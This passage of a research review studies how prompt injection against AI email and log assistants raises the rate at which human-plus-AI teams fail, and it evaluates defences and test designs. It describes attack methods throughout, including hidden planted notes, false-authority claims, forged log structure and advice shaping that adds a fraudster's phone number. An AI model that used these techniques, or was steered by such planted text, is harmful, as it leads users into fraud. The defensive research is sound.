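The same overall score can be consistent with very different values of a and w. In the intrusion task that Tariq and colleagues set, GPT-4 alone missed half of the intrusions, people alone missed 41%, and people with GPT-4 missed 25%. With these figures, the formula becomes 0.5a + 0.5w = 0.25. If people ignored GPT-4's verdicts, a and w would both be 25%. If they heeded every warning, a would be 50%. An attacker who made GPT-4 call every intrusion normal would raise the failure rate to a, and we can't tell from the study whether that is better or worse than the 41% that people missed on their own. In the phishing task, the model caught every phishing email, so the 6% that people missed with its help is a rough estimate of w and doesn't help estimate a.

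### Refusals and persuasive explanations

Assistants also refuse, give malformed answers or hedge. The formula can include any number of such responses, as long as each has its own share of the attacks and its own chance of leading to the harmful action. If r is the share of attacks that produce no usable answer, and n is the chance that the person acts after one, then:

F = m·a + r·n + (1 − m − r)·w

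Koide and colleagues count anything other than "phishing" as a success for the attacker, so an attack that gets 50% of emails called safe scores the same as one that gets 20% called safe and 30% refused. With the clerk's numbers, the first attack has a team failure rate of 35%. The second has a rate of 20% if a refusal makes her as careful as a warning would, 26% if she decides as she would without an assistant, and 35% if she takes the lack of a warning as reassurance.

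A person may plausibly take an assistant's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues) gives the example of an operator who fails to react to a dangerous situation because the computer raised no alarm. It also cautions that blaming "over-reliance" may lead to training that addresses only some of the causes. A clerk might fail to react because she has learned, correctly, that her assistant usually warns her when something is wrong.

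An attacker can also raise the team failure rate without changing any of the assistant's verdicts, so a test that only counts verdicts would not detect the increase. If the assistant is made to give more convincing reasons for "safe" and a rises from 60% to 80%, the team failure rate at m = 50% rises from 35% to 45%, and the break-even point drops from 40% to 29%.

The attacker can do more damage by corrupting the warnings. Suppose the assistant calls only 5% of the fraudulent emails safe, but half of its warnings include advice to confirm the change by ringing the number in the email's signature. If 60% of the clerks who get that advice change the bank details, then w, the share of warned clerks who make the change, rises from 10% to 35%, and the team failure rate rises to 36%. The firm would do better without the assistant, even though it flagged 95% of the attacks.

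### Warnings about the wrong danger

Even an assistant that nobody has manipulated can give a warning that points the wrong way. Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, gave five models 300 invented conversations between a renter and someone offering a home. In each of the 240 scams, exactly one thing was wrong:

- The contact wasn't who he claimed to be, or had no authority to act for the organisation.
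- He might be a real agent, but he had no control over this particular property.
- The renter had too little independent evidence to proceed safely.
- The contact and the property were genuine, but the payment or documents were to go through an unauthorised channel.

The model read the conversation in up to five stages. At each stage, it chose to continue, verify, warn or stop, and named the problem it suspected. Xu and colleagues count everything except "continue" as an intervention. The table gives the number of conversations:

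| Model | Scams with an intervention (of 240) | Right problem named at first intervention | Interventions in legitimate conversations (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 28 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 120 | 107 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 133 | 82 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 231 | 195 | 1 |

Claude intervened in 231 of the 240 scams but named the wrong problem in 36 of them. Thirty-five of those mistakes were in the 60 scams about control of the property. Claude intervened in 51 of these and named the right problem in only 16. It intervened in all of the other 180 scams and named the wrong problem in one.

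Suppose a real letting agent offers a flat he has no right to let. The assistant warns the renter that the agent may be an impostor. She rings his agency, which confirms that he works there, and she pays the application fee. The warning led her to make a check that the scammer could pass. A general instruction to stop would have protected her better than a warning about the wrong kind of scam.

The study had no human participants, so nobody knows how often a wrong diagnosis leads someone to pay. It also fixed the scammers' messages in advance, whereas a real scammer who learned what worried the renter could send her evidence on that point.

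How the researchers presented the conversations also affected the results. When the models read the whole conversation at once, GPT-4o named the right problem in 50% of scams, up from 34% at its first intervention in the staged version, while Claude fell from 81% to 63%. GPT-4.1-mini recognised a problem with the contact's authority in 31 of 60 complete conversations but recommended continuing in all 31. A test should therefore present material the way people will use the assistant and score the recommendation separately from the diagnosis. It should also score timing separately, because a warning that arrives after the renter has paid comes too late.

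### Groups for a joint test

A joint test needs at least three randomly assigned groups. One group judges the items without advice. The second sees the model's advice on ordinary malicious items, and the third sees its advice on those items after an attacker has altered them. Comparing the two groups with advice shows how the attack changes people's judgments. Comparing the third group with the first shows whether people do worse with the attacked advice than with none.

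If the attacker's changes are visible, the group without advice should judge both the original and the altered versions. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of a visible change, such as a new typing error. One version is enough if the changes are invisible.

The group that works with the assistant and the group that works without it should contain different people. Tariq and colleagues found a learning effect when participants worked first with the assistant and then alone. This effect is good for training, but it means that those participants' results from working alone no longer measure how people do without having used the assistant.

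All groups should also get harmless items that resemble the attacks. *PiMRef* (2025), which presents a phishing detector, includes a small user test with five phishing emails and five genuine ones. The genuine emails were account-security notices, which the researchers chose because their urgent tone resembles phishing. But the phishing emails were all fake invitations from conferences or journals, so a participant could have classified every email correctly by topic alone. For the accounts clerk, the best harmless items would be genuine messages from suppliers who have changed banks.

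The researchers should then report how many genuine requests each group refused or delayed. Otherwise, an assistant that warned about everything could look excellent, because m would be zero and the failure rate would equal w.

Testers also have to choose whether to show the advice to everyone or only to people who ask for it. People who ask are probably already suspicious, so their *a* may be lower than that of people who get the same verdict without asking. A test of an automatic inbox summary should show it to everyone. A test of a chatbot should let participants decide when to consult it, and should also count attacks on those who never do.

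### An attacker who has to fool both

Attackers adapt, so the test should include an attacker with access to the assistant, a stated number of attempts and whatever feedback a real attacker would get. The score should also depend on what the victim would notice, because an attacker scored only on the assistant's verdict may choose an attack that no person would fall for.

Suppose a conspicuous note in the email leads the model to call 80% of attacks safe (m) but also makes clerks suspicious, so they fall for only 30% of the attacks the model calls safe (a) and 5% of the rest (w). The team then fails on 25% of attacks. A hidden note leads the model to call only 50% of attacks safe, but clerks fall for 60% of those and 10% of the rest, so the team fails on 35%. An attacker who aims for the highest m picks the conspicuous note, and the test then understates the danger.

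To avoid this, researchers could collect several attacks that work on the assistant, try them on a small number of people, and然 use the most damaging attack in the main test with new participants. Using the same people to choose the attack and measure its effect would exaggerate the effect, because an attack can look the most damaging partly by luck.

The human part of such a test takes months, during which the model may change. Researchers can avoid some of the repeated work by estimating a and w separately for each kind of advice, ideally by showing the same attack with a "safe" verdict to some people and a warning to others. When a new model comes out, they can measure its m and recalculate the team failure rate. This avoids the mistake of multiplying by the rate for people without advice, because a and w already include the effect of the verdict. But the estimates hold only if the new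 model's explanations are about as persuasive as the old one's.

### Rare attacks and repeated decisions

In many experiments, half of the emails are phishing. Fraudulent requests are rare at work, so most of the warnings the clerk sees there may be false, and she will probably heed them less than a participant whose warnings are nearly always right. If this raises w from 10% to 25%, the team failure rate at m = 5% rises from 12.5% to about 27%, close to the 30% for clerks with no assistant.

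*Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) describes a more realistic test. Each participant played an employee called Pat Jones and read five emails, only one of which was phishing. One attack in five emails is still far too many to be realistic, but participants had no reason to look for phishing because the researchers told them the survey was about email habits and miscommunication.

In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), 115 students and university staff processed a set of emails under a low or high workload. The researchers then asked them how familiar the email program was, how realistic the scenario seemed and whether they had handled the messages like their own. A joint test of the person and the model could also vary workload and ask these questions. Workload matters because a busy clerk has more reason to accept the assistant's verdict without checking.

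At a realistic rate of one attack per 200 genuine requests, collecting a thousand decisions about attacks would also require 200,000 decisions about harmless messages. To reduce that number, the main test could raise the rate to perhaps one in 20, and a smaller test could vary the rate to see how much w changes.

Participants should also make many decisions in a row, because people's trust changes with experience. They should find out about mistakes only when they would in real life, because immediate feedback could make them warier than they are at work. Researchers should randomize where the attacks fall in the sequence to see whether a long run of good advice raises a.

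### Measuring what people do

The test should measure whether the person takes the harmful action, such as changing the bank details, typing in a password, closing an alert or merging the code. The account and the money can be fake.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three things that studies of wrong AI advice often mix up. *Scepticism* means recognising that an answer may need checking, *verification* means checking it against another source, and *reliance* means letting it affect the decision. The paper also distinguishes attempted verification from successful verification. All 18 studies in its table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two scepticism.

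Measuring the earlier steps is no substitute for measuring the action. A clerk may doubt the email and ring the number in its signature to check, but the number is the fraudster's, and she may still update the record. A study that recorded only her doubt or her phone call would count her as protected.

Self-reports can mislead in the same way. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who searched with an AI tool were more satisfied than those using ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate. Records of what participants did, such as whether they opened a source, changed their answer or asked a follow-up question, are better evidence.

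The verdict needs the same caution as the self-reports, because a good model doesn't guarantee a good decision. In a medical study that Blanchard and colleagues cite, members of the public who consulted leading models identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did on their own, and did no better than people using their usual sources of information. The models' knowledge evidently didn't reach the users through the conversation, and a test of the models alone would have missed this.

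To measure overreliance, researchers often ask people for a decision before and after they see the advice, then count how many abandon a correct answer. This shows who changed their mind, but people who have already committed to an answer may be harder to sway than people who read the advice first. Comparing people who receive advice with a separate group who don't avoids this problem. For attacks the model missed, the difference between the rates at which the two groups are fooled gives the average effect of the false reassurance, though it can't show which individuals were misled.

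### How many people the test needs

The required numbers depend mainly on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For two failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent judgements in each group is approximately:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means accepting a one-in-20 chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, or a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference if it is real. In the clerk's example, attacked advice leads to failure 35% of the time and no advice 30%:

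N = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

A test with three groups of that size needs about 4,100 judgements of attacks. But it takes only about 50 judgements per group to show that the attack makes the advice worse, by comparing 12.5% with 35%. Researchers with a modest budget can therefore show that an attack does damage long before they can tell whether people would be better off without the assistant.

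The judgements have to be independent, but ten judgements from one person aren't, because some people are more trusting than others. The usual correction multiplies the number of judgements required by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of judgements per person and ρ measures how alike one person's judgements are. If k is 10 and ρ is 0.1, each group needs about 2,600 judgements, which takes 260 people instead of 137. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* avoids the problem by giving each person a single phishing email and letting nobody take part twice.

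Judgements of the same email aren't independent evidence about emails in general either. If 1,370 people all judged one fraudulent message, researchers would learn very little about how people judge other messages. Xu and colleagues handle a similar problem by calculating uncertainty from the 20 rental scenarios behind their 300 conversations, instead of treating every conversation as independent. The resulting confidence intervals are wider but more realistic. Llama's false alarm rate of 32%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 50%.

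### Simulated models and simulated people

Pandey and Bhujang tried simulating the model's half of the problem. Alongside their tests of GPT-4o-mini on security logs, they wrote a program that used earlier research on planted instructions to predict how often each attack would work. They compared its predictions with the real results in all 48 combinations of attack, defence and task.

| Task | Correlation with the real model | Average error of the simulator | Average error if it had always predicted 0% |
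|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling events | 0.22 | 30 points | 13 points |
| Summarising events | 0.42 | 27 points | 26 points |
| Recommending a response | 0.47 | 22 points | 13 points |

The last column comes from the published success rates. On every task, guessing that the attacks never worked would have been more accurate on average than using the simulator, though only slightly for summaries.

The simulator's worst mistake was about direct commands to ignore earlier instructions. It predicted that these would get 92% of attacks labelled benign when the model had no defence, but the real figure was 0%. Such commands had worked well in the earlier research but failed against GPT-4o-mini. The simulator was right about one important result, predicting 95% for forged log structure in undefended summaries, where the real rate was 96%, but nobody could have known in advance which of the two predictions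 was accurate.

Pandey and Bhujang built the program so that others could check their software without paying for a model. They recommend using simulators only to generate hypotheses. Their comparison covers one simulator and one model, so a better simulator might do well.

Simulating the person is riskier still, because the experiment is supposed to measure a and w. A simulated clerk who follows the assistant whenever her trust exceeds 0.7 will behave as the programmer decided. A language model playing the clerk could fall for the same planted text as the assistant, or spot things that a busy person would miss. Simulations can still help researchers find out which assumptions matter and therefore what to measure in people.

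### How existing studies compare

Morales Flores (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Assistance on User Spam Detection*, compared people who had a language model's help in judging emails with a separate group who had none. The study had 295 participants, each of whom judged four emails, and 155 of them were in the group without help. The table compares it with other experiments on two requirements that are hard to do without, corrupted advice and a record of what people did:

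| Study | People | Comparison without advice | Advice deliberately made wrong or corrupted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saka and colleagues | 489 | Yes | No, imitated ordinary mistakes | Accuracy and confidence |
| Schiller and colleagues | 453 | Yes | No | Sorting emails |
| Morales Flores | 295 | Yes | No | Judging emails |
| Tariq and colleagues | 58 | Yes, same people | No | Judging emails or network traffic |
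| *PiMRef* | 20 | Yes | No | Judging emails |
| Fan and colleagues, *When AI Persuades* | 205 | No | Yes | Trust ratings |
| HAT-Lab | 303 | No | Yes | Whether people noticed |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | No AI advice at all | No | Clicks |

Some studies had a proper baseline, but those that corrupted the advice had none and didn't record harmful actions. The only experiment that recorded clicks had no assistant. The study of a chatbot that gave poor security advice did observe whether people followed it, but the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give bad advice, so the study can't show how often an outsider could make it do so.

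Most of the samples are also too small for the most important comparison. In the study by Morales Flores, people with help made 560 judgements. Even if all of these had been independent and about spam, they would be well under half of the 1,370 needed. *PiMRef* had ten people in each group, so each group made 50 judgements of phishing emails. Even if those judgements are treated as independent, a sample of that size can reliably detect a change from 30% only if the change is about 27 percentage points or more.

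The small study also scored "unsure" as a wrong answer. That makes sense for measuring how well people recognise phishing, but a clerk who is unsure and leaves the bank details unchanged has not failed. Schiller and colleagues found that support systems made no significant difference to how people sorted emails, but this doesn't rule out an effect on what people would do with those emails. A warning may not change how often people label an email "phishing", yet still make them hesitate longer before paying an invoice.

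## Which defences protect the final decision?

A defence can act at any point between the fraudster's email and the changed bank details. Most defences that researchers have tested act on the email or the model, and the tests measure the model's answers. These tests can show that the clerk would get better advice, but some attacks will still fool the model, so the firm also needs a defence that works when the advice is wrong.

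### Removing text the person can't see

The simplest defence against content that the model can read but the person cannot see is to remove it before it reaches the model. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Barracuda recommends stripping out hidden elements and invisible characters in this way.

In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) tested this on models that answer questions using web pages. They planted commands in 6,200 pages written in the style of social media, using places such as hidden text, image descriptions and invisible characters. The prompt included an instruction to ignore any commands in the pages, and an attack succeeded if the model followed the planted command anyway.

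| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 24.9% |
| Clean up unusual characters | 21.3% |
| Remove hidden elements | 13.1% |
| Both, plus answers that must quote and cite the pages | 4.7% |

Removing hidden elements made answers only about 3% slower, and together with the character clean-up it left the models unable to answer roughly two more questions in a hundred. On 2,350 real pages with all the defences on, attacks adapted to get around them raised the success rate only from 4.3% to 5.4%, but the attackers didn't know the full prompt.

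About half of the remaining failures came from visible commands, which this kind of cleaning does not remove. The test also counted only commands, so it shows little about false claims, which were the bigger problem for phishing detectors.

Hidden text can be hard to identify. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a survey of planted text on real websites, opened each page in a browser and checked whether the text was tiny, faint, covered or off the screen. Shrinking the text's container to almost nothing was more common than using the standard setting for hiding it, so a filter that looked only for that setting would miss a lot of hidden text.

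*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) detects hidden commands in documents without needing a list of every way to hide text. It extracts a document's text and picks out passages that resemble planted commands. It then makes an image of that part of the page and reads it with character recognition. Words that are in the file but not in the image must be hidden. Character recognition can read nearly white text that people can't, so the program blurs faint areas before reading the image.

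PhantomLint found the hidden text in all 113 real documents that contained some, and raised three false alarms in 3,257 conference papers. The first result is less impressive than it sounds because Murray found most of the 113 by searching the web for well-known planted phrases, and PhantomLint picks out suspicious passages by comparing them with a list of ten similar phrases. A hidden note that calls an email a staff training exercise might match none of them, so an attacker would try that next. Checking every passage would catch such notes, but it would add to the 68 or so seconds the program already takes per paper and would also flag harmless hidden text, such as the preview lines in many newsletters.

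A check for hidden text has to happen before software turns a PDF into plain text, because the plain text doesn't show which words were invisible (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026, *CrackedPDFs*). Their detector uses both the text and the file's structure, and it correctly classified 95.9% of a balanced set of attacked and harmless PDFs. They don't claim that it would do as well on real documents or on new ways of hiding text.

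Hidden text is also evidence of an attack, and that evidence is lost if a program silently deletes the text. A mail program could instead withhold the text from the assistant and tell the clerk that the email contained words she couldn't see. Nobody in these four studies showed people such a notice or measured their decisions.

### InjectDefuser

Log fields, code comments and visible claims will reach the model whatever the filter removes. InjectDefuser, the defence that Koide and colleagues built for phishing detectors, is meant to make the model treat such text with suspicion. It has three parts:

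- *Prompt hardening* places the page between markers that contain a random identifier, which the phisher can't predict and so can't easily forge. The prompt instructs the model to treat everything between them as untrusted, including claims that the page is for research or training. It also lists the parts of the web address separately, so the real domain stands apart from any reassuring words around it.
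- *Allowlist-grounded retrieval* looks for a brand name in the page's title and description, finds that brand's genuine domains in a database and adds them to the prompt.
- *Output validation* checks that the answer has the required form. It repairs small errors and treats large ones as possible signs of manipulation.

The table gives the results with all three parts. The last row shows how often the plain prompt flagged the same ordinary websites.

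| | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, 2,000 built pages | 0.3% | 26.1% | 61.7% | 36.7% |
| Attack success, 200 addresses | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, 225 altered real pages | 8.9% | 25.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| False positives with InjectDefuser | 1.2% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 25.2% |
| False positives with the plain prompt | 1.6% | 5.2% | 2.0% | 6.5% |

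With GPT-5, only five of the 2,000 built pages got through, while Llama 4 still failed on more than 60%. The defence consists largely of instructions and reference material, so its success depends on how well the model uses them. When the planted text was only in the address, Grok did better with the older detailed prompt, which let through 2%, than with this defence.

GPT-5 failed on 20 of the 225 real pages (8.9%), a far higher rate than on the built pages. The real pages carried only three of the five types of planted text, but that explains little of the difference. Even if all five failures on the built pages had involved those three types, the failure rate for those types would have been about 0.4%. The 8.9% figure is probably the better guide to how often GPT-5 would fail in real use.

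Gemma flagged a quarter of the ordinary websites, so it may seem resistant to attacks partly because it flags more websites of every kind. At that rate, the accounts clerk would get about 50 false warnings for every 200 genuine emails.

InjectDefuser's processing took about three of the 15 seconds GPT-5 needed per site, and the extra text cost less than a tenth of a cent. Keeping the list of genuine domains up to date is more expensive. A general list would also leave out most small suppliers, so the clerk's firm would need its own supplier records.

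Koide and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the defence. Such an attacker could try a cover story that the prompt doesn't mention, or leave the brand out of the page's title and description so that the search for genuine domains finds nothing. The study also had no human participants, and a person might have recognised some of the remaining failures as broken answers.

### Why fixed answers didn't stop false authority

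Pandey and Bhujang compared four ways of running their log assistant. The first had no defence. The second marked each log field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third also removed suspicious phrases before the model read the entry. The fourth kept the markings but, instead of removing phrases, limited the answer to a few fixed choices. The table gives the overall average success rate and the rates for two of the most effective attacks:

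| Mode | All attacks and tasks | False authority, labels | Forged structure, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 26.6% | 68% | 96% |
| Marked fields | 17.3% | 15% | 75% |
| Marked fields, phrases removed | 13.2% | 22% | 27% |
| Marked fields, fixed answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% |

Fixed answers have the best average partly because that average includes two types of attack that rarely or never worked. Across the three tasks, false authority and forged structure together succeeded about 51% of the time with no defence, 33% with marked fields, 23% with phrases removed and 24% with fixed answers. Against these two attacks, fixed answers are no better than removing phrases.

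They failed to stop false authority because they restrict what the model can write after it has read the attacker's note. A model misled by the note from a supposed administrator can still output "benign", which is one of the permitted labels. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that having fewer choices makes the problem worse because the forged authority then shifts more decisions to "benign". This would fit the rise from 15% to 33%, but they didn't test the explanation.

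Fixed answers are more useful against advice shaping. If the assistant can show only one of three prewritten sentences, an attacker can't add a telephone number or a link, the way one did in the false Gemini alert. But the person no longer sees the model's reasons, which sometimes reveal the attack even when the verdict is wrong.

Direct commands also corrupted more summaries when phrases were removed (15%) than when the fields were only marked (5%). A command to ignore earlier instructions is a sign of an attack, so removing it may have made the entry look more innocent. An attacker could also reword the note until the filter no longer recognised it. The study did not test attackers who revised their text, and no analyst read the output.

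### Showing who wrote the evidence

Pandey and Bhujang also recommend that an assistant cite the log fields behind any "benign" judgement and that the screen keep showing where each field came from. An analyst could then see when the judgement rested on a sentence that the visitor wrote in the user agent. They don't test this design.

The closest test comes from Guo and Wei, whose quote-and-cite rule made the model rewrite any sentence that lacked a citation. The rule worked best against commands in plain view, cutting their success by 78%. But an assistant can quote a source accurately and still mislead the clerk if the source is false, for example if the fraudster's email claims that the supplier's auditors have approved the new account.

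The label therefore needs to show who could have written the quoted text. A firm could go further and allow a reassuring verdict only if it rests on something the sender doesn't control, such as the firm's own record of the supplier. Santos-Grueiro's rule for tracing evidence to its origin worked similarly on reports about programs, but that test didn't include people either.

Quotations help most when they make checking quick. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. The clerk needs only a few seconds to compare the account number in the email with the one on file. Three paragraphs on the sender's tone would take her longer to check than the email itself, and an attacker could supply convincing material for them.

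Another easy change is to replace "safe" with "no sign of fraud found", which is more accurate because the assistant has only failed to find a problem. The new wording might also remind the clerk that she still has to decide. But she would see it on nearly every genuine email and might soon read it as "safe". Tariq and colleagues found that people followed confident advice more often, so the assistant should use cautious wording only for reassurance and keep its warnings definite. Their study didn't compare the two phrases, and the effect of the change on decisions is unknown.

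### Warnings that interrupt the task

The HAT-Lab experiment by Li and colleagues compared three kinds of warning. One group saw a disclaimer once, at the start. Another saw a small icon and a reminder beside every answer. The third had to acknowledge a box that interrupted their work when the assistant's output was suspicious before they could go on.

| Warning | Attacks on which people noticed something unusual |
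|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder beside each answer | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% |

Only 24% of the first group remembered the disclaimer, so it can't have helped many people. The interruption worked better, but people still didn't notice three-quarters of the attacks.

The alert helped far more with cover letters and web searches than with travel bookings and email. The rate rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with the alert for cover letters, and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, but only from 7.9% to 15% for travel bookings and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking, since a person can look over a letter quickly but needs longer to check prices or work out whether an email is genuine.

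This account fits the studies of when explanations help, but HAT-Lab didn't vary how much effort checking took within a task. The percentages also suggest that the alert group had only about 20 people per task. That is enough to take the rise to 40% seriously, but each 15% figure would represent three people. If this account is right, a general "be careful" alert will do little for the clerk. The alert should give her an easy way to check, such as the supplier's telephone number from the firm's records.

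The question itself may account for part of the overall improvement, because someone who had just dismissed a warning box had an obvious reason to say they had noticed something unusual. The researchers didn't report whether the alerts stopped people from choosing the wrong candidate or installing the malicious library.

Warnings also made some people trust the assistant more. Among those who missed the attacks, people who saw reminders or alerts often reported a greater rise in trust than those who saw only the disclaimer. One IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". They took the warning as a sign that somebody was looking after them.

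Li and colleagues argue that people appreciate useful interruptions, citing high ratings for how pleasant the system with alerts was to use. But people who missed the attacks despite the alerts rated it higher (an average of 4.59 out of 5) than those who noticed one (3.96). A company that judged its warnings by customer satisfaction could easily keep the ones that don't work.

Every task in HAT-Lab contained an attack, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to alerts after a week of false ones. A real product would also need a detector to decide when to show an alert. An attacker would try to avoid setting it off, or set it off so often with harmless messages that people dismissed the alerts without reading them.

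### Training with simulated attacks

Li and colleagues suggest using HAT-Lab as a training simulator, where employees encounter a manipulated assistant before they meet one at work. In the reminder and alert groups, more than 90% of the people who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future.

That is weak evidence that the training works, because it comes from people's own predictions, made right after the researchers had drawn their attention to the problem. It also leaves out those who noticed nothing, who presumably needed the training most. Greater caution could also make people reject good advice. A better test would give trained and untrained staff a mixture of honest and manipulated advice some weeks later and record what they did. Training takes up staff time, and an attacker could switch to a method that the exercises hadn't covered.

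### Deciding before seeing the advice

An employer can also require people to record their own judgement before the assistant shows its verdict. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step designed to make someone think before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that such steps reduced overreliance in earlier research, but that people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

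Steps that make people think before accepting AI advice don't always work. According to *AI Watchdog*, they reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did in experiments with single decisions. But when 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, three such steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. They did worst with people who don't enjoy thinking hard about problems. *AI Watchdog* reports no known test of these steps against an assistant that manipulates its user over a long conversation.

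At this step, the clerk would read the email and note whether she would change the bank details, and only then see the AI's advice that "this looks genuine". She might then remember that the supplier's bookkeeper hadn't mentioned a new bank. But once she has committed to a view, she may also be slower to accept a correct warning.

Suppose the step reduces the share of clerks who act after a false "safe" from 60% to 40%, but raises the share who act despite a warning from 10% to 15%. (These numbers are invented.) If the assistant misses half the attacks, the team failure rate falls from 35% to 27.5%. If it misses only 5%, the failure rate rises from 12.5% to about 16%. With these numbers, the step helps only if the assistant misses more than one attack in five.

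It also helps with *errors of commission*, in which people follow wrong advice, but not with *errors of omission*, in which they miss problems that the aid didn't flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI code auditors, distinguishes these two kinds of error. The clerk can judge an email before asking about it, but an analyst who wants a summary of a million log lines can't judge them first, because the summary is meant to spare her from reading them.

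An attacker would respond by working harder on the person's first impression. The fraudster could ring the clerk before sending the email, so that she has already decided the request is genuine when she opens the email.

### Confirming the change with the supplier

The clerk's best protection may still be to phone the supplier on a number already on file, because that check doesn't depend on the assistant's answer.

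Replying to an emailed request doesn't count as a separate check. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes an attack in which a finance team received a request to change bank details, apparently from the chief executive, and replied to confirm it. A forwarding rule in the chief executive's mailbox hid the reply from him and sent it to the attackers, who could answer any questions. The team then sent $247,500 to the attackers' account. Underhill's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) makes clear that this was a demonstration, not a real theft, but a criminal who had broken into a mailbox could set up the same rule.

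Barracuda also recommends human approval for payments and changes to supplier details, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Approval adds little protection if the second person reads the same email and AI summary as the first. The approver should confirm that someone has made the call and check which number they used.

The firm should also require the call for every change of bank details, including those that raise no suspicion. If the clerk calls only when something seems wrong, an attacker who gets the assistant to label the request genuine also prevents the call. The firm's accounting software could block the new account until a second employee has recorded the check.

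If clerks make the call nine times in ten regardless of what the assistant says, and the call always exposes the fraud, a team failure rate of 35% falls to 3.5%. The rate falls less if the clerks who skip the call are mostly those the assistant has reassured. Barracuda's demonstration doesn't measure either effect, since nobody in it made a call.

The main drawback is the time these checks take. At ten minutes each, checking 200 genuine changes a year would take a firm about 33 hours, and some suppliers will be hard to reach. A fraudster who knows about the rule would try to corrupt the check. He could ask the firm to update the supplier's telephone number a month before he sends the new bank details, so changes to contact details need the same protection. He could also ring the clerk and offer to confirm everything on the spot, or falsely claim in the email that her colleague has already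 made the call.

Security analysts need a similar rule for closing alerts. Pandey and Bhujang propose that an assistant shouldn't be allowed to recommend inaction unless software can check the evidence for it, and that a person should review decisions with serious consequences. The analyst could open the original log entry before closing the alert, which takes a minute or so. With hundreds of alerts a night, she will probably do this only for the ones that look serious, so an attacker could avoid the check by making his alert look minor.
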